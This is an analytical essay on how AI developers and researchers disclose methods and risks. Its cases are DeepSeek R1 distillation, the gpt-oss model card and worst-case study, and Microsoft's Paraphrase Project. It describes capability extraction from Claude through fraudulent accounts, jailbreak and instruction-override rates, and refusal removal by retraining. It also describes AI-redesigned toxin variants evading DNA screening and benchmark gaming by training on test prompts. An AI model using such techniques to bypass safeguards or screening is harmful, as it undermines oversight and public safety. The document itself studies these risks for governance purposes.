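DeepSeek trained six existing models from the Qwen and Llama families on the roughly 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.5% and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6%. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens each and totalled some 4.3 billion, about 0.03% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base.

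DeepSeek did not publish the samples, but anyone could generate more by running R1. In the Open R1 project, the AI company Hugging Face collected 350,000 of R1's reasoning samples, checked them and released them as a public dataset. It then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the dataset and reported in *OpenR1-Distill-7B* that the resulting model reasoned as well as DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model. The project's training commands in *open r1* are set up for a single machine with eight H100 processors.

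Hugging Face's Open R1 project planned three steps: reproducing the distilled models, then the pure reinforcement learning, and then the whole sequence from base model to finished model. According to a copy of its notes, *Open Reproduction of DeepSeek-R1* (2026), it had announced the completion of only the first step by the end of May 2025. Although the training method had been published, the step Hugging Face finished first was the one that relied on R1's outputs.

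Muennighoff and colleagues needed far fewer examples. They chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired each with a written chain of reasoning, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 50% on AIME 2024. Adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning early made it continue and raised the score to 57%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early release of o1, had scored 44.6%.

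The reasoning in the first version of s1 came from Google's Gemini, whose weights Google had not released. That version needed an open base model and 1,000 well-chosen Gemini outputs, and it used neither R1's weights nor its outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that the team later replaced the Gemini reasoning with reasoning from R1.

### What each release contributed

Many of these projects began with a version of Qwen2.5-32B, so their AIME 2024 scores give a rough idea of what each kind of material added.

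| Model | Starting point | What its developers added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's experiment | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning with a tenth of the steps | 48.1% |
| VAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | A later form of reinforcement learning | 60.4% |
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 samples from Gemini, and forced extra reasoning | 57% |
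| DeepSeek's distilled model | Qwen2.5-32B | About 800,000 samples prepared for R1 | 72.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | Weights of DeepSeek's distilled model | More reinforcement learning | 79.7% |

Qwen2.5-32B scored between 47% and 60% on AIME when trained with the published method, and 72.6% when trained on R1's outputs. A group that started from DeepSeek's released weights almost equalled R1's score. The developers reported these scores themselves and tested under different conditions. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little.

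Every model in the table also depends on Alibaba's earlier work on Qwen2.5. DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only after it moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters.

Part of the base model's contribution may come from memorization. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models could reconstruct many problems from older mathematics tests, while Llama 3 could reconstruct few. This suggests that Qwen2.5 saw those problems in training. If so, its scores on old tests overstate what any later method taught it.

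Newer problems are a fairer test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports independent tests of several of these models, with margins of error. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 15.7% (±2.7 points) while its base model solved none of the problems, so the method did improve the model. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 39.0% (±5.9 points). Training on R1's outputs therefore again worked better than using the published method, although the distilled model started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

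DeepSeek released no training data, so the groups that reproduced its work supplied the public datasets, much as the Brown students had supplied a public copy of GPT-2's training data.

### Accusations of distillation

In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

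Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that DeepSeek's denial was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications had shown that the method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Those replications show that DeepSeek did not need to copy, but they do not establish whether it did.

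Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It reported that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. If so, hiding a model's raw reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't stop people from asking the model for a substitute.

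Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models. It objects that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 under a permissive licence and expected other researchers to distill it.

Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's accusations from its post, which summarises the evidence without including the records. That evidence consists of internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The post also doesn't establish how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but readers can't infer this from the number of exchanges, since 1,000 good samples were enough for s1 and millions of poor ones might achieve little. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter,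 because it competes with all three companies and supports the export controls on advanced chips that the post defends. The accusation doesn't settle the dispute over R1 either, because it concerns a different developer's model and the post gives no dates for DeepSeek's activity.

### Who could use the description

Whether describing a method passes on the capability depends on what the reader already has. Someone with one ordinary computer could do almost nothing with DeepSeek's description, though they could download and run the smallest distilled model. A research group limited to small models would gain something from the description. One project in the replication survey used reinforcement learning to bring Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 36.7% on AIME 2024, but training the same base model on R1's outputs brought it to 55.5%.

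The description was most useful to groups that had a strong base model, a large cluster of processors and experience of reinforcement learning, but had not worked out the training method themselves. The claim that documentation can be published without releasing usable capabilities fails for these groups, which are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. More groups enter this zone whenever someone releases a better base model or computing becomes cheaper. OpenAI had less to gain because it already had a working method.

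The method also depends on quick, reliable checking, so it transfers easily to mathematics and programming. DeepSeek used it much less for tasks such as writing, because a model can learn to get higher scores from an unreliable judge without doing the task better. The method would also be difficult to apply to work that someone must test in a laboratory, since each attempt takes time and materials. A developer deciding whether to publish a similar method could therefore ask how easily a computer can check success at the harmful task.

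### The case for publishing methods

Because DeepSeek published its method, other groups could test its claims. They repeated its central experiment and found that a simpler version worked with fewer steps. Their work also gave Tunstall grounds for judging the dispute with OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI could test OpenAI's claims about o1 this way. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who also reviewed the paper, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*) that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms.

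Peer review also improved the documentation. DeepSeek removed some of the human-like language it had used about the model and added details about its training data and safety. The revised paper reports that R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of a set of risky questions, and to 85.9% when the questions included jailbreaks. DeepSeek's external filter reduced the second figure to 4.3%. People who download R1 do not get this filter automatically, and DeepSeek advised anyone offering the model as a service to add similar controls. People who download the model can also alter its weights, a risk OpenAI later examined with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

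The reviewers may have seen training data that the public did not. DeepSeek wrote that it had uploaded its training data as an attachment for the review, but the revised paper has only a placeholder where the public link should be.

Publication also widened access to research. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads from Hugging Face, and Sun thought almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on it in some way. Later projects have been more open than DeepSeek. Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model released in November 2025. Its developers published its data and intermediate versions as well as its final weights, so researchers can study how its abilities changed during training.

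## gpt-oss: documenting a model whose weights anyone can change

Of everything DeepSeek released with R1, the weights helped other groups most. In August 2025, OpenAI also released the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They write out their reasoning before they answer, as R1 does, and anyone may download, alter and redistribute them. OpenAI published a model card with them, and a separate study of how dangerous the larger model could become if someone retrained it for misuse.

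### What changes once the weights are public

A developer that hosts its model can screen questions and answers, record what users do, and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, explains why most of this control ends when the weights are released.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep it and share it. The developer's filters stay on its own servers, as DeepSeek's did when it released R1. The weights include the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but users can undo that training. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it.

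A model card reports tests of one particular set of weights, so its results may not hold once someone changes the model or gives it new tools. A company may retrain its copy on legal documents, a hobbyist may remove the refusals, and someone else may connect the model to a search engine. The card's refusal results don't apply to a copy that no longer refuses, and its capability results may be too low for a copy with better tools.

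### The model card

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company avoided the term "system card" because other people would build the systems around these models and make their own decisions about safety.

The card discloses more about how OpenAI built the models than the GPT-4 report did. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million processor-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. The smaller has 20.9 billion parameters. The card also describes the architecture in detail, but OpenAI had to disclose that for anyone to run the weights. OpenAI wrote much less about what a download does not reveal. It described the training data as trillions of tokens of text, focused on science, coding and general knowledge, and said that its reinforcement learning was similar to what it used for its reasoning model o3.

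Both models are strong at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, without tools, the larger one scored 95.8% and the smaller one 92.1%, compared with 79.8% for the original R1. The smaller model has about 3% as many parameters as R1 and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI also reported where the models did worse than o4-mini, a hosted model of similar ability:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
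|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the operator when a user tried to override its instructions | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Kept the operator's instructions secret from a user | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Answered short factual questions wrongly | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| Answered questions about people wrongly | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

The gpt-oss models resisted a standard set of known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. But OpenAI concluded that operators, the businesses or people who run the model for others, might get less protection from written instructions to gpt-oss than OpenAI gets from written instructions to o4-mini. It pointed out that operators could train the model further to resist the jailbreaks they encountered.

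OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users, but it could not do this with gpt-oss, because anyone who runs the weights can see everything the model writes. As with o1, OpenAI left the reasoning unpolished so that operators could monitor it. The reasoning may therefore contain false statements or unsafe content, so the card advises operators to filter or summarise it before showing it to users, which OpenAI would have done itself with a hosted model.

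### The worst-case study

Earlier open-weight releases came with tests of how often the released model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would modify the model. The team, all at OpenAI, trained internal copies of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested them. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

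OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have trained such a model from scratch. Shevlane and Dafoe think this group gains the most from published weights.

The study compared the altered copies with o3 to gauge how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms. OpenAI had already judged o3, a hosted model, to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, a model at the High level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study also compared the copies with open-weight models to gauge marginal risk, using R1-0528 (an updated R1), Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI, and Qwen 3 Thinking from Alibaba.

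In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main tests and lower on the other three. It answered written questions well but did not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though some of its leads were small enough to be noise. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. However, on a new test of practical troubleshooting, both versions of gpt-oss were clearly better than the other open models.

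SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528.

The extra training achieved less in cybersecurity. On professional-level contest problems, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the five simulated attacks on a computer network. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to poor general skills, such as managing time and sticking with promising approaches, which gpt-oss had already had extensive training to improve.

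OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. The study concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capability that was openly available, without substantially advancing it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

### How far outsiders could check it

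The study probably exaggerated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than rival open models. The team did not retrain the rivals, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with models closer to their ordinary state. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a well-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the tasks that worried OpenAI.

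OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting whose questions were not available online.

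The card also lists the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected, with its reasons. One was to drop a test of laboratory procedures from the criteria for the High level because the test represented real work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it thought removing it would leave a major gap. Readers can therefore see where people who saw the unpublished training details disagreed with OpenAI.

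The outside evidence is weaker on marginal risk. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so the finding that these two models nearly matched the altered gpt-oss depends on OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI gave the reviewers more detail than the public and did not release the altered weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that even their published outline could help an attacker, but judged that the benefits of openness outweighed that risk. Researchers can also check many of the card's claims themselves, because they can run the same model without OpenAI's permission. Outside researchers could not do that with GPT-4, and OpenAI could change the hosted version at any time.

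### How specific the card should be

The card discloses that users overrode the operator's instructions in 22% of one set of tests on the larger model. If OpenAI were hosting gpt-oss, it could reduce that figure with more training and then replace the model for everyone. But because people run their own copies, the weakness stays in each downloaded copy until its owner addresses it.

In computer security, researchers customarily warn the vendor before they tell the public. This works poorly for released weights, because a developer has no date by which it can expect most copies to be safe. Details too dangerous to publish on the day of release may be just as dangerous two years later.

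The operator of a copy now has to repair it, and so needs to know what kind of weakness it has, how often and under what conditions the weakness appears, and what reduces it. OpenAI's card provides most of this. It describes the test and gives the failure rate, but it does not print the messages that succeeded. In the invented example of Tern, this would mean publishing the score and the task description. A successful message would be convenient for an operator testing a repair, but anyone could also use it against every unrepaired copy. It might also work on similar closed models, since Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in them.

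A vaguer card would not protect people much. Attackers who have the weights can test them in private for as long as they like, so they are likely to find a common weakness without help. Many operators have no time to run such tests, so a vague card would mainly leave them uninformed. Developers therefore have more reason to describe a general weakness in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, but less reason to publish a working example.

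Even a general description of a flaw might sometimes be dangerous. The developer of a hosted model can keep quiet until it has fixed the flaw, but the developer of an open-weight model can fix it only before release. A flaw too dangerous to describe is therefore a good reason to delay releasing an open-weight model.

The card should also state which results would still hold if someone changed the weights. Refusal rates apply only to the model as released. Results for knowledge and skill apply more widely, but they are closer to a minimum of what the model could be made to do, so a worst-case study should accompany the card.

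### Removing hazardous training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, its developer has less to hide and attackers have less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch with and without text about biology that could be misused. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. A filter that checked suspect documents more carefully before removing them used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

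The team measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, while random guessing should score 25%. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

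O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training. Retraining on unrelated text also left the protection in place, but it quickly undid one of the earlier methods. This matters because many people retrain open-weight models for innocent reasons.

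However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Adding one of the older methods helped, but no defence the team tested withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small and weak by 2025 standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the hazardous-material filters it had built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well in biology, even though o4-mini had not had the same reduction. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since halving a dataset is quite different from removing a subject, but it suggests that readers learn very little from a model card's statement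 that the developer "filtered" the data.

O'Brien and colleagues complained that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had measured success. They released their own code, data and models. A full list of excluded documents could help someone put the material back, so a developer might reasonably publish the categories, amounts and test results but show the list only to an outside evaluator.

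Evo 2, a DNA model with public weights, is an example of disclosure by category. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from all the main branches of life. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and disclosed the exclusion, which allowed outside researchers to test the safeguard. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 partly because the deliberate exclusion provided a controlled starting point.

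Readers need to know exactly where such an exclusion ends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the missing viruses as those known to infect humans, a much smaller group. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) later found that excluding data moderately weakened a model in the chosen area but did not durably stop people from restoring the ability.

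### How developers document open-weight models now

OpenAI's card and study are much more thorough than the documentation most open-weight models receive. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They looked for four things:

| What the model came with | Models | Share |
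|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-related content in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety content is on the high side because the researchers searched for keywords, so a card that only warned that the model "may generate harmful content" could count. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections gave only warnings like this, without explaining how the developer had tested the model or when the model had failed. More popular models did not have fuller documentation. The amount of documentation depended mainly on the developer, and Meta and Google mentioned safety much more often than Alibaba's Qwen team.

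Many cards also omitted which other models had shaped the one described. A distilled model, for example, may inherit refusal behaviour as well as skills from the original. Without this information, an operator can't tell where the model's safety behaviour came from or whether it has inherited a known flaw. Chae and colleagues proposed a separate "safety card" to record these influences, the origin of the model's safety training and the results of realistic tests.

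The researchers also found that about 61% of the models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which gives users broad rights and, in their view, leaves no room for restrictions on use. gpt-oss has both an Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. If they are right, OpenAI might struggle to enforce that policy, and it would have little means of detecting violations anyway.

A stricter count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by The Indian Express, produced a much lower figure. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted only specific safety results that it could match to a named model, not general claims that a developer had tested or trained for safety. Only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had such results, and only nine had them by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

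The companies may have tested more models without publishing the results, so the count measures only disclosure. SemiAnalysis did not give comparable figures for American developers, and the reported totals do not separate open-weight models from hosted ones. Even so, the low number of results available by launch is a particular problem for open weights. DeepSeek, for example, published most of its safety results for R1 eight months after it released the weights.

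### The dispute over marginal risk

O'Brien and colleagues cite Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) among the researchers who emphasise the benefits of open models, including transparency, research and less concentrated power. They cite Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023), on modification and unmonitored use, among those who emphasise the dangers. Kapoor and Seger later helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which sets out the considerations without recommending a policy.

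One argument for releasing weights is that people who can't afford to train a model can adapt an open one to a minority language, study its flaws, or process medical records without sending them to another company. Another is that withholding the weights does little for safety if the marginal risk of releasing them is small, which OpenAI's study was designed to test.

Supporters of restriction can accept marginal risk as a measure and still object to how developers use it. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they were released partway through the work. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell even though the model had not become safer. If a series of such releases later proves too dangerous as a whole, nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

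Two models with equal scores can add different amounts of risk if one is hosted and the other can be run privately. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards. But someone who misuses a hosted model risks detection and may lose access, whereas nobody monitors a private copy.

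Both sides can cite evidence on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind on prominent benchmarks. They used 2025 data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single scale. In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues suggested that open models might continue to spread the misusable abilities of leading models within a few months of those models' release, though they did not measure the gap.

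Because open models follow hosted ones so closely, withholding a model may delay wide access by only a few months, which weakens the case for restriction. But those months may be valuable if people use them to repair software or prepare other defences. When a hosted model becomes dangerous enough to need strict safeguards, an open model of similar ability may soon be available without them.

OpenAI had already decided to treat a hosted product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss. It decided to release gpt-oss because it found that the model stayed below the High level even after hostile retraining and added little to existing open models. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. Once one does, later developers could no longer rely on staying below that level, but they could still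 truthfully claim that their models add little to existing open ones. The researchers therefore advise developers to consider the absolute risk of a release as well as its marginal risk.

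## The Paraphrase Project: publishing a biosecurity finding with its data and code held in tiers

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft had to decide what to publish about a weakness in the safety checks run by companies that make DNA to order. Unlike OpenAI, which decided how much to publish about its own model, gpt-oss, they were dealing with a weakness in other companies' systems. A scientist who wants to study a protein sends one of these companies the genetic sequence that encodes it and receives the DNA within days. Before making the DNA, the company checks who the customer is and runs screening software that mostly looks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens.

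While preparing a case study for a workshop that October, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, asked whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software no longer recognised it. According to Microsoft's feature article *The Paraphrase Project*, they generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin and tested them with two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and the variants passed undetected.

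*Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, puts the number of companies at four. It also quotes Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, who ran 10,000 variants through his company's screening software, which caught almost none of them.

The team worked on computers and never made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The tests showed that the software could not recognise the designs, not that AI had produced thousands of new poisons.

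### Repairing the software first

A White House biosecurity official who read the first paper at the workshop told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it. Horvitz and Wittmann followed the computer security custom of first warning the people who could fix the flaw. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that all the major screening programs had a fix within a week or two.

That first repair dealt with ricin, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) to find out whether the repair worked more generally. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the team generated more than 75,000 variants. They then used computer predictions to estimate which variants were most likely to work like the original protein, since screening most needs to catch those.

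Before the repairs, results varied widely, and some programs flagged barely any of the variants predicted most likely to work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the repairs, several programs caught an average of 97% of these variants and missed about 3%. These figures depend on the team's predictions about which variants would work.

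Some later evidence is reassuring. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study, done with harmless stand-in proteins, which suggested that the design tools might not be able to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software. Wittmann and colleagues also tested four repaired programs on orders that contained only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two worked without further changes, even on pieces much shorter than the US government's 2024 screening framework required. The other two did better after upgrades. The team still expects screening by similarity to become less effective as design tools improve, and wants new software that predicts what a sequence does.

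In about July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The preprint followed about five months later. Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about applying computer security's disclosure custom to AI matter less here, because companies can patch screening software and fairly few of them run it. The patch has no effect on orders sent to a company that has not installed it.

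### A paper too vague to reproduce

Wittmann said that repairing the software took a week or two, but deciding what to put in the paper took between a year and a half and two years. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, and got contradictory advice. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, recalled that some people thought nobody should ever share such information because the consequences of misuse could be catastrophic. Others told the team that nobody could build defences without the information.

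The Tech reports that the journal *Science* rejected the first submission because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, because the team was trying to prevent replication by people with bad intentions. He gave a milder account in the podcast, saying that the team had withheld some sensitive details and explained why, and that the reviewers asked for some of them anyway.

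The reviewers had good reason to ask, because someone who doubts the 97% figure needs to know which sequences the team tested, how it decided which were likely to work, and which ones each program missed. Without the list of missed sequences, nobody can check the main result, but the same list would be useful to someone who wanted to order a dangerous protein. In the invented example of Tern, a task description was enough for a reader to judge what a score meant. Here a general description could not support the claim, which was about how the programs handled particular sequences.

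Alexanian said that researchers who had read several papers on AI and biosecurity found the Paraphrase Project paper much more convincing because it contained data. Many of the other papers had left data out, and she thought this was often because of worries about information hazards.

The team decided what to withhold using a test of marginal risk, asking what harm someone could do with each kind of data and whether publishing it would change the risk at all. The design tools were already freely available, so a skilled person could rebuild much of the work. Beal reasoned that it was pointless to keep the finding from anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours. The test allowed the team to restore what Alexanian described as a lot of information left out of the preprint, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025.

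### The IBBIS tiers

For what remained, the authors set up a system of tiered access run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation where Alexanian is technical lead. She described three tiers, each more useful to a would-be attacker than the one before:

| What the tier holds | How it might help someone do harm | What a researcher could check with it |
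|---|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Saves the work of setting up the design tools | Whether another screening program catches them |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Identifies the ones that got through | Whether the reported detection rates are right |
| The code | Provides the whole process ready-made | Whether the study can be repeated from the beginning |

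Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by Horvitz, describes how the system works. Applicants give IBBIS their identity, their affiliation and their intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Before they receive anything, successful applicants must sign an agreement that covers how they will use the material and includes a promise not to disclose it.

Alexanian said that the team modelled the checks on how DNA companies screen their customers. The committee starts by assuming that most people should get access and looks for reasons to exclude someone. An applicant needs a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS sends anyone it rejects a list of its reasons and invites a reply.

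Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to store and share the material in perpetuity, an arrangement copied from a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. If IBBIS can no longer do this, another trusted organisation will take over. The rules also allow the material to be declassified once the risk has subsided, though Horvitz's public summary gives no criteria for deciding when it has.

This is much more definite than OpenAI's 2023 plan to share further details of GPT-4 with unnamed outside parties, because a researcher who wants the Paraphrase data knows where to apply and what to send. Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for handling an information hazard. The team used the system again in July 2026 for the data behind its follow-up study.

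Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied for access or how many have received it. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell what share of applicants the committee approves. They also can't tell whether anyone has used the material to repeat the study, which was the reason for keeping it available.

Independent replication would be valuable because some of the authors come from companies that make or use screening software. For now, most readers have to rely on the reviewers at *Science* and on the published totals. The follow-up study identifies the four programs only by number, so DNA companies can't tell from it which ones did worse, even though its authors warn that differences between the programs are a risk for companies choosing one.

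### Tests that keep their questions private

Researchers who study AI and biology often face a smaller version of the same problem. They ask models or people difficult questions about dangerous subjects, and publishing the questions and answers might teach readers something harmful, so they usually publish scores and describe the questions only in general terms.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models help people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some participants could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval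 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets without models, and the novices with models beat them on three.

The paper reports enough about its design for readers to look for weaknesses. One group had only ten people, who alternated between working with and without the models. The other had 47, most of whom did a single task. Everyone knew whether they were using a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the study doesn't show how they would have done with more time or with the same models. None of the tasks involved laboratory work. A separate randomised trial with models from mid-2025, cited in the paper on BioTIER described below, tested novices in a real laboratory and found no statistically significant uplift overall. It may have been too small to detect one, because many participants in both groups failed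 to complete the full sequence of tasks.

Readers can inspect the questions in LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the study's eight sets, because they are public. Others are proprietary, so readers have to trust that the questions were sound and the answers correct. But a few participants found questions from the two public sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early as a result. A test designer may therefore keep even harmless questions private to prevent cheating.

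Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, present a test of what models refuse to answer. It comes from SecureBio, the non-profit that helped test gpt-oss. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

- 249 on the narrow range of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe, which a model should refuse to discuss with general users
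- 149 on research that has legitimate uses but could be misused, which a model might discuss with verified scientists
- 144 on ordinary biology, or on harmless aspects of risky subjects, which a model should always answer

The third set matters because a model could get a perfect safety score on the other two by refusing every question about biology. Marshall and colleagues want developers to protect a small amount of dangerous information without obstructing research and teaching. They also suggest that biosecurity researchers could, after further vetting, see answers in the most dangerous category to test what a model still knows.

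SecureBio offers BioTIER to AI developers for testing models before release, and maintains a public tracker of how often leading models refuse or answer. Anyone can read the paper's account of the categories and follow a model's scores over time, but they would need the prompt and the model's reply to judge whether a particular refusal was sensible. A prompt reveals less than an answer, but a list of 249 questions that experts chose for their danger could still be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

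Offering the prompts to developers also creates a weakness, because the tracker grades those same developers. A company could train its model to refuse the exact prompts, improving its score without making the model better at recognising similar ones. SecureBio could guard against this by withholding some prompts from everyone.

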